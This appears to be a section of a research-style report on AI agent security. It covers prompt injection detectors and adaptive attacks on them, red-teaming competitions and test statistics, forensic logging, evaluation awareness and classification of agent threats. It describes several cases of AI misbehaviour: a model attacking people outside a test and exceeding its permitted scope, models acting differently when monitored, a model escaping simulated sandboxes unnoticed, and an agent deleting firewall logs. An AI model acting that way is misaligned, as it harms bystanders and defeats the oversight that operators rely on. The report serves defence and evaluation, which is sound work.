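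A common remedy is to screen everything with a fast filter and send only what it flags to a slower, more thorough model. If the second check in the illustration also had a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were unrelated to the filter's, it would keep about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones. At about a second per item, checking the day's 10,094 alerts would take less than three hours of computing. In practice the errors are probably related, since both models may well flag the same odd but harmless document, so the improvement would be smaller.

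The effect of false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. In Claude Code, the agent usually tries again in a different way. If every false alarm ended the task, even a good detector could make long tasks impractical. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, a task with 100 harmless tool results has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

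Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that researchers fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks revised in this way. The defences included special instructions, extra training, text filters, and tests based on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

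The researchers kept each defence's original test tasks where they could, but replaced the fixed attacks with ones they revised in response to the defence. They used several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and assumed that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attack beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

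Many of the successful attacks didn't look harmful. A filter could have caught them only by flagging more harmless text, adding to the false alarms that are already a problem because attacks are rare.

The test favoured the attackers in some ways. The automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which someone emailing a company from outside would rarely see. The researchers also tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. Their results show that the published claims were unreliable, but not how often real attacks get past a filter.

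By late 2026 the strongest models had become much harder to attack, but not immune. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that in a public attack competition, transferred attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used a group of 16 cooperating AI agents, which could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models, resisted the attacks in only 66 of 100 scenarios. The researchers had turned off Google's separate defences, so this result applies to the model rather than a complete product. The attacking agents were also trying to trigger harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse.

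A smaller test targeted an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's separate defences left on. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each.

Three less capable Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon and never succeeded within 150 attempts per scenario, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios. A defence that passes current tests may therefore do worse when attackers later get more capable models.

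Anthropic reports better results for its action check combined with a probe that screens tool results. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models protected by both, and none succeeded. But the testers had developed the attacks against a different Claude model, not against these defences. Even without the extra protection, attacks on the recent Claude models had an average success rate of only 0.09%, so the test gives little evidence of how much the detectors contributed.

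In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had evaded the action check, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that improvements to a detector can carry over to new attacks, though an attacker could then study the improved version.

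A defence can also look strong because the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to resist injection, tested its own and other defences with an automated adaptive attack. Most runs never achieved a partial success that the attack could learn from. The paper did not count this as a success for the defences, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Researchers have also put less effort into defence than attack. The review by Hossain and colleagues included 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper.

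Narisetty and colleagues go further and conclude that organisations should stop relying on recognising attacks and instead enforce fixed rules on what the agent may do. In their tests, one such system, Progent, cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and say stronger attacks remain untested.

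### Working out afterwards what happened

If nobody recognises an attack in time, the organisation still has to find out what happened. Suppose the email assistant has sent a confidential contract to a stranger. An attacker may have planted an instruction, the assistant may have misunderstood its owner, or someone may have stolen the assistant's key. Each cause calls for a different response, but the mail server's log looks much the same in all three cases.

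Investigators learn little from giving the assistant the same request just once more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the context or changes in the agent's surroundings. If the assistant would send the contract in 20% of reruns, there is about a one in three chance that it would not send it in any of five reruns. Investigators therefore need many reruns, and they need the original tool results, because a web page or inbox may have changed since.

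Logs can be difficult to use even when they are complete. An agent's records include long chains of reasoning and a lot of repeated text. When several agents share a job, each may have its own log. The agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after separate agents have planned it, looked up the details and carried it out, so an investigator can't explain the error from any one log. A tool may also do things that the monitoring doesn't cover. For example, the agent's log might record that it called a document converter, but not that the converter sent a copy to another company.

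The agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory use, reasoning, decisions and changes in privileges, as well as which tools the agent used and what information they returned. For the contract, a useful log would need at least the following:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The owner's exact request and the developer's instructions at the time | Whether anyone with authority asked for the contract to be sent |
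| Every tool result as the model received it, with its source | Whether an email or web page contained an instruction to send it |
| Each memory the agent saved or used, and the task that created it | Whether the instruction arrived during an earlier task |
| Each tool call in full, and the receiving system's own record of it | What left the organisation, where it went, and whether a tool did something the agent did not request |
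| The credential used and the computer that used it | Whether the agent sent the message or someone else used its key |
| The model version, its settings and any messages from other agents | Whether investigators can repeat the session fairly |
| Detector scores, refused actions and human approvals | Whether a warning appeared and who dismissed it |

With these records, investigators can compare explanations. If an email told the assistant to send the contract, and the assistant never sends it in many reruns without that email, the email was almost certainly the cause. If the assistant read no such text and often sends the contract when the owner's request is vague, it probably made a mistake. If the mail server received a message that the harness never sent, investigators should look for a stolen key or an unmonitored tool.

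Even a complete log may not reveal the intent behind an instruction. For example, a colleague might write "send the contract to all parties" in a note meant for a person, and the assistant might obey it. The log would show the same sequence of events as an attack, so investigators would have to ask the colleague what they intended.

The agent must not be able to change the evidence. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. The logs also need protection from outsiders, since a full record of the context contains every confidential document the agent has read.

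### What detection is still good for

Nasr and colleagues broke all the filters they tested, but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Like a more resistant model, a filter also makes attacks take more effort, even for skilled attackers. If attackers can't practise on a copy of the system, each failed attempt may leave a record.

Those records help an organisation find repeated campaigns. Suppose a detector catches only 12.5% of attacks and an attacker sends 40 different versions of a malicious email. If each detection were independent, the detector would catch at least one version 99.5% of the time. Similar emails tend to get similar scores, so the real figure would be lower. But once an analyst has confirmed one attack, the organisation can search every inbox for the same sender, link or wording to find versions the detector missed. This works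 against campaigns like the one on ClawHub, where hundreds of malicious skills shared a method, but does little against an attacker who writes one email for one victim.

Detectors can also trigger a pause, which requires less certainty than concluding that an attack is under way. Claude Code stops and consults the user after the check has refused three actions in a row or twenty in a session. One refusal may be a false alarm, but a series suggests that an attacker or the agent's own persistence is pushing it towards an action it shouldn't take.

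Whether a pause stops an attack then depends on the person who responds to it. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Plans differ from single actions in other ways, but these figures suggest that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many routine ones. An organisation that wants its staff to examine each request carefully therefore has to keep pauses rare, which again requires a detector with few false positives.

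## Whether testing before deployment can show that an agent is secure

An organisation that can't count on recognising attacks as they happen can attack its own agent before deploying it and see which attacks succeed. Attackers adapt to an agent's defences, so the result of such a test depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and how hard they tried. By contrast, a few dozen crash tests can reveal a lot about a car, because the walls and lorries it might hit don't change in response to its design.

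### How a test works

AgentDojo, which Liu and Abbasi and colleagues used to test detectors, is an open-source test set that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack messaging account, each with its own tools. It contains 97 ordinary tasks a user might request and 629 security cases, each pairing one of those tasks with an attacker's goal.

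Suppose the user asks the agent to read this morning's messages and book a meeting, and an attacker wants the agent to send a login code to an outside address. The testers plant the attacker's instruction in one of the messages and run the agent. When it finishes, a short program checks the simulated outbox and calendar. If the outbox contains a message sending the code to the attacker, the attack succeeded. If the calendar contains the meeting, the agent completed the user's task. The testers therefore don't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

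The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Usefulness under attack is the share of those cases in which it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. Testers need both figures, because an agent that refused to read any messages would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

AgentDojo's original scores are for models from 2024, and current models do much better on the tests that their developers now report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

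### Attacks written for the model under test

An agent's score on a security test can depend heavily on the attacks used. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it.

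Both measurements used the same model, and the first alone would have suggested that the agent was fairly secure. The new attacks, designed for the office setting, also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system in advance.

CAISI also added more serious goals for the attacker, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted web address, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a fake link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. CAISI's staff also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. Bugs in a test set can make an agent look more or less secure than it is.

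An average success rate can hide the most dangerous results. The average across five of the attacker's goals was 57%, but one goal was to send a harmless email and another was to run a malicious script, which often succeeded and could have given an attacker control of the user's computer. The most elaborate goal was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. CAISI warns against dismissing large data thefts just because they succeed less often. A low success rate on a long plan may also mean only that the agent wasn't capable enough to finish it, in which case a more capable model could be more dangerous.

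The 81% figure applies to one model that is two years old, but Kurakin and colleagues found a similar gap between borrowed and tailored attacks when they tested recent Gemini models.

### A public competition

Gray Swan has also paid members of the public to attack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model followed an attacker's instructions at least once.

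In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A program checks whether the assistant marked the message as read. In most scenarios the attack must also stay hidden, so a language model scores the assistant's final answer for any sign that something went wrong.

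The table compares the models with the lowest and highest attack success rates.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when the agent calls tools | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Success rate when the agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard | 1.1% | 16.2% |
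| Success rate of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Participants found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios, although the average attack success rate was only 0.5%. An owner whose agent does one of those jobs would care more about the working attack than about the average.

A few skilled people strongly influenced the results. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, this text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, some of the models would probably have looked more secure.

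The researchers also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks on a weak model and tries them on a strong one may therefore see them all fail, even though the strong model is vulnerable to other attacks.

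Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks that get a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But an expert who already knew what worked could succeed much more than 8.5% of the time, because the rate counts every attempt, including clumsy ones and ones that participants never submitted for judging. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, though customers may well leave it on.

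Gray Swan has repeated the competition because fixed tests go out of date quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also mentions a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, which are closer to what customers use than a model alone is.

### How much a clean result proves

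Suppose an attacker tries an attack 100 times, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. When CAISI tried each attack on its five goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, practically all of the attacks would have worked at least once. Some must have been very unlikely to work however often CAISI repeated them.

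Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation in February 2026, show the same pattern. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level, so repetition helped the attacker less than the simple formula predicts. With safeguards, the chance of success within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a buyer who saw only the coding result would have been badly misled about the model's security.

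If 300 independent attacks on an agent all fail, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, which is just under the 5% cutoff for rejecting a rate. An agent with a rate slightly below 1% could still have passed the test, and an attacker who then sent it 100 different emails would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

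When every attack attempt in a test fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the true success rate. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each protected Claude model and none succeeded, so the true rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures, to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

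Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the attempts as a random sample of what the agent will face, but testers can sample only the attacks they know about. CAISI could have run AgentDojo's existing attacks a million times and measured their 11% success rate very precisely, without learning that another attack would succeed 81% of the time.

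### Threats that few studies have tested

Testers can also miss a threat because they never try it. Baek and colleagues therefore separate the threats that researchers have tried on a working agent from those they have only described. They label each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses (such as the one between an agent and a tool), the security property it violates, and the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. For example, poisoning a memory that several agents share affects stored knowledge, crosses the boundary between agents, and damages the integrity of that knowledge.

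As part of their review, Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that carried out attacks and published code, data or other materials, along with 11 sets of security tests. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on a single agent through its prompts and reasoning, its memory or its tools. Less of it concerned threats that persist, unfold over long tasks, arise between agents and people, or spread through complex groups of agents. The studies also measured success in different ways, seldom tested defences against attackers who adapt, and often recorded too little of the agent's state for others to repeat the work reliably.

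These gaps matter because a short test of one agent can miss a problem that appears later, as Yang and colleagues showed in their memory experiments. Baek and colleagues also describe backdoors in an agent's planning that stay inactive during ordinary evaluation because they respond only to a particular trigger.

The threats that the review found neglected may still have been studied. The AgentWorm trials, for example, provide evidence on multi-agent attacks because they followed infections through chains of agents. The reviewers chose the 22 studies partly because the materials were public, and they note that work without public materials may still be sound. Ten of the 11 test sets came from studies in that group, so the two counts largely describe the same evidence. Public code may also be incomplete or fail to run. The review is better evidence of which claims outsiders can readily examine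 than of what companies have tested in private.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make results unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would after deployment. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's tests of models before release and concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report on the research (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

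Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. Its investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge scored each session from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the sessions reached that score, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

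A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well because it wants to pass, which makes the results too favourable. It may instead do something harmful because it thinks nothing is real, and testers may be tempted to excuse it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. In simulated versions of the exercise, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can persuade itself that a real target is simulated can make the same mistake once deployed.

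The effect on prompt injection tests is harder to predict. A model that finds a planted instruction in an obviously artificial inbox may suspect a test and refuse, when it might have obeyed a more natural instruction. But the most widely successful attack in Gray Swan's competition worked by telling models that they were in a simulation, so a model that already believes this may be easier to hijack. Researchers could learn more by trying the same attacks in both realistic and obviously artificial settings.

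Mythos 5's results also show that a good score on one threat can reveal little about another. The model had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark in June, but in July it went outside the permitted scope in AISI's exercise without any attacker telling it to. Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. These should help catch the same failure in later models, but Anthropic still has difficulty identifying the most worrying behaviour before release.

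### What tests can still establish

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies judge that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". If validation means showing that an agent will stay secure in every situation, the evidence supports them. A tester can't try every sentence an attacker might write, and the model may behave differently in a test than in real work.

Finding a flaw in an agent is much easier than proving that it has none. One successful attack shows that the agent is vulnerable, even if the tester chose the attack badly or found it by luck. After Eykholt and colleagues bypassed the list of approved commands in the bug-fixing assistant, its developers could fix the flaw before a criminal found it, and use the same attack to test later versions.

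Tests can also help a buyer choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for this use because the models in the competition differed sharply in security, and general ability did not reliably predict it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Uneven effort by the attackers does not seem to explain the differences between models, since most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers and the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition.

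A ranking is most useful when the test resembles the work the agent will do. Most models in the competition were most vulnerable when calling tools, but Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a screen. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted injection at least as well as its predecessor, but refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. A company worried about hostile emails could reasonably choose a different model from one worried about dishonest employees.

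Buyers also need to check which attempts a percentage includes. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If refusals are counted as failures, the model escaped without triggering an alarm in about 16% of all runs.

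The hospital from the earlier example could learn most by testing its whole product, including the harness, the tools and the access rules, with people who have time to invent new attacks. It would need to test again after changing the model or tools. If the testers get a patient's record sent to the wrong clinic, the hospital has good reason to delay the launch, but if they fail, it knows only that these testers did not find a way in the time they had.

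## Whether agent threats can be classified and counted consistently

An organisation with limited time has to decide which attacks to test for and which defences to pay for first. Many start from a published list of threats or a count of past incidents. A list works best if two people reading about the same case would usually put it in the same category, and a count is a useful guide only if the recorded incidents are representative of all incidents.

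### What the main schemes classify

The best-known lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, names ten categories of risk. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for what evidence a case needs to belong in each category. The table shortens these rules and adds the kind of fact each one requires.

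| OWASP category | Evidence the rule requires | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects what the agent is trying to do. | Effect on the agent |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions. | The agent's action |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials or delegated rights. | Means |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A skill, server, package or model is hostile or compromised. | Route in |
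| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to. | Consequence |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored material affects later work. | Route in, with a delay |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts a message between agents. | Route in |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began. | Consequence |
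| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong output and takes the harmful action. | Who acted |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope. | The agent's behaviour |

The categories describe different aspects of an event, so one event can belong in several. A malicious skill from ClawHub came through the supply chain and ran code that should not have run. Where the user pasted the command, it also exploited the user's trust, so all three labels apply. Kumar and colleagues applied the list to 451 records of agent failures and assigned 964 labels, an average of 2.14 per record, and 350 records had more than one label.

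Even a single category can cover several causes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs. These causes correspond roughly to the three competing views of what makes agents dangerous, so a high count of tool misuse would not be evidence for one view over the others.

MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It suits a team that wants to imitate an attacker, but it has no obvious place for an event without one, such as the Replit database deletion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds a similar split among schemes for AI incidents in general, where some classify incidents by cause and others by harm.

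Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting threats by type of attack. A mathematically altered input to a model and a false document in an agent's memory might both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the memory system. Chu therefore sorts threats by which of seven layers of the system they target: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the surrounding ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. A second scale records whether an attack takes effect within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions. The slowest class on this scale covers attacks hidden in the model's training and harm with no distinct hostile input.

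This shows designers more clearly where to put a control, but people can still disagree about which layer a threat belongs to. Chu places prompt injection mainly at the tool layer because the injected text enters there. David C, who attributes the weakness to how language models process text, would presumably place it in the foundation model.

The rule for settling doubtful cases also affects Chu's results. Chu sorted 116 papers into the grid, and only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%) concerned slow attacks on the top three layers, an area Chu regards as neglected and especially dangerous. But Chu's rule put ambiguous papers in the lower layer and the faster class, which moves them out of this area. The shortage of papers is probably real, since the share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the coding. Its exact size is less certain, because one person did all the sorting and nobody checked whether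 a second person would agree.

### Whether a control can detect an attack at another layer

Chu also presents a theorem that a control at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack localised at another. If this applied to most real attacks, an organisation would need a separate detector for every layer. How widely the theorem applies depends on what "localised" means.

Suppose a detector receives only some of the data an agent produces, such as its tool calls. This data has one probability distribution in harmless sessions and another in attacked sessions. Whatever rule the detector uses, its detection rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If an attack doesn't change the distribution of tool calls, the distance is zero,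 and the detector flags attacked sessions at the same rate as harmless ones.

The theorem is therefore true almost by definition if a localised attack is one that leaves no trace at other layers. But few of the attacks that worry an agent's owner fit that definition. An agent affects the world through tool calls, so an attack that enters through an email, a memory or another agent usually has to produce a tool call to do damage. Suppose a poisoned memory leads an assistant to upload files to an unfamiliar address in 60% of attacked sessions, and the assistant also does this in 2% of harmless ones. A monitor that sees only tool calls could flag these uploads and detect 60% of the attacks with a 2% false positive rate, although the attack came through memory. Claude Code's action check relies on such traces. EchoLeak left traces in an email, in Copilot's answer and in a request from the employee's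 browser.

Chu makes a stronger claim in the introduction, that a defence at one component can't detect an attack "routed through" another. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because an attack that passes through one component on its way to another isn't confined to either.

A control can detect an attack only if the attack affects the data that the control inspects. A filter that scans incoming email, for example, can't detect a hostile tool description that doesn't pass through it. For each control, an organisation should ask what data it inspects and what a given attack would change in that data. Some controls don't need to detect anything. A payment system that refuses invoices above £5,000 limits the loss from an attack at any layer.

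### One request with four labels

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort agent risks into five groups of their own. Their example of a patching agent shows how much a label can matter. In the example, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

An investigator could reasonably file this case in at least four ways:

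| Label | Reason for choosing it | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider misuse | An employee asked for something they had no right to do. | Restrict who can instruct the agent, and monitor staff. | An outsider who gets the same request to the agent through a poisoned document |
| Excess privilege | The agent could delete logs, which patching does not require. | Remove its write access to the logs. | An employee who asks it to install a harmful patch |
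| Tool misuse | The agent used an ordinary file tool destructively. | Require a person to approve deletions. | A reviewer who approves a request that looks like routine maintenance |
| Unintended behaviour | The organisation deployed the agent to install patches, and it did something else. | Give it clearer instructions, and train and test it further. | A differently worded request that the model still obeys |

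In OWASP's agentic list, the case fits both identity and privilege abuse, because the employee benefited from the agent's rights, and tool misuse, because the agent stayed within those rights. It arguably also fits rogue agents, since Kumar and colleagues' rule includes in that category an adversary's use of an agent outside its authorised scope. In Chu's scheme, the deletion belongs to tool execution, but the loss of the logs also makes it harder for the organisation to hold anyone to account, which is a governance problem. A catalogue of attack techniques such as ATLAS would direct attention to what the employee did and away from the permission that made it possible.

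A separate guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), comes closer to fully explaining the case under the heading "confused deputy". It recommends both limiting what the agent may do and checking whether the person making a request is entitled to make it. Removing the agent's access to the logs seems the best first step, because it works regardless of who sends the request or why. An organisation that had recorded the case only as insider misuse might have dismissed the employee and left the agent unchanged.

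In a real case, the employee's intention might also be uncertain. "Clean up" can mean compressing old files to save space, and an employee who meant that has not misused anything. The insider label depends on what the employee intended, which is harder to establish than the agent's permissions because those are recorded.

Some researchers deal with overlap between labels by ranking them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) uses the label "unchecked authority" for cases where an agent did roughly what someone asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have stopped for approval. That describes the patching agent well, but the label applies only when no other cause does. A fixed order makes labelling more consistent, but it also makes the lowest-ranked causes look rarer than they are.

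### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues' registry is one of the most careful attempts to count agent failures. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, for events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each supported by a source and a quotation. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

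The registry separates realised harm from demonstrations, so EchoLeak counts only as a demonstration. Another field shows how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
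| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm. This figure depends mostly on how much work researchers publish. If they published 200 more demonstrations next year and no further harm occurred, the share would fall to 27%, although agents would be no safer. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail, because it doesn't include the number of agents in use or the tasks they complete without trouble.

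The same problem can create false patterns. Among the 336 records where a generative AI system itself took the action, realised harm appears in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. However, the assistant records are nearly all vulnerabilities and demonstrations, while more than half of the autonomous agent records are real attacks or safety failures. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types, which gave 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy could still be a cause of harm, since autonomous agents may have more real failures precisely because they are autonomous, but the registry data aren't enough to tell.

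A few prolific publishers also affect the totals. One independent research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records. Excluding those records raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding all records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The researchers marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, where it can be unclear whether the agent acted, was only the target, or produced output that a person acted on. Of the 380 records they classified as actions by an agent, 33% involved realised harm. That share could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how one classifies the debatable cases.

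The choice of what to count matters as much. The registry gives each campaign one record, however many victims or malicious files it involves, so the 335 ClawHub skills that Koi linked to one campaign would add as much to the total as a single flaw that a researcher found and nobody exploited. If the registry counted files instead, one prolific criminal could dominate the figures. Either method is defensible, but readers who compare totals from different catalogues need to know which one each used.

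Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer, Anaconda, sells agent-security products. This gives the company an interest in making threats look numerous, though the decision to separate real harm from demonstrations works against that interest. Their method of checking labels is a more serious limitation. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. The reviewer could catch mistakes, but someone who sees a plausible label is likely to accept it. The researchers therefore report no measure of agreement, and nobody knows how often an independent reader would have chosen the same labels.

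The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that combines 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks. The cases covered three of the registry's twelve kinds of system: 434 resembled workplace assistants, 434 resembled browser agents and 186 resembled programming agents. The kinds left out include systems of several agents and shared memory stores. Every case also involved an attacker's instruction in a tool's response, so none tested for the kind of failure found in the 92 records with no adversary.

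InjecAgent is designed to test indirect injection, so its narrow range is not a defect in itself. But a company might mistake a good score on all 1,054 cases for evidence that it had tested its agent's security broadly. The registry does not show which gap matters most, because the number of records in a category depends on what people disclosed.

### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models, including those that are not agents. The August 2026 edition ranked prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, up from sixth the year before. OWASP (2026) describes the list as the work of hundreds of AI security experts. For the first time, the project compared the experts' vote with a record of incidents.

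ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 records and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the experts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the experts' vote.

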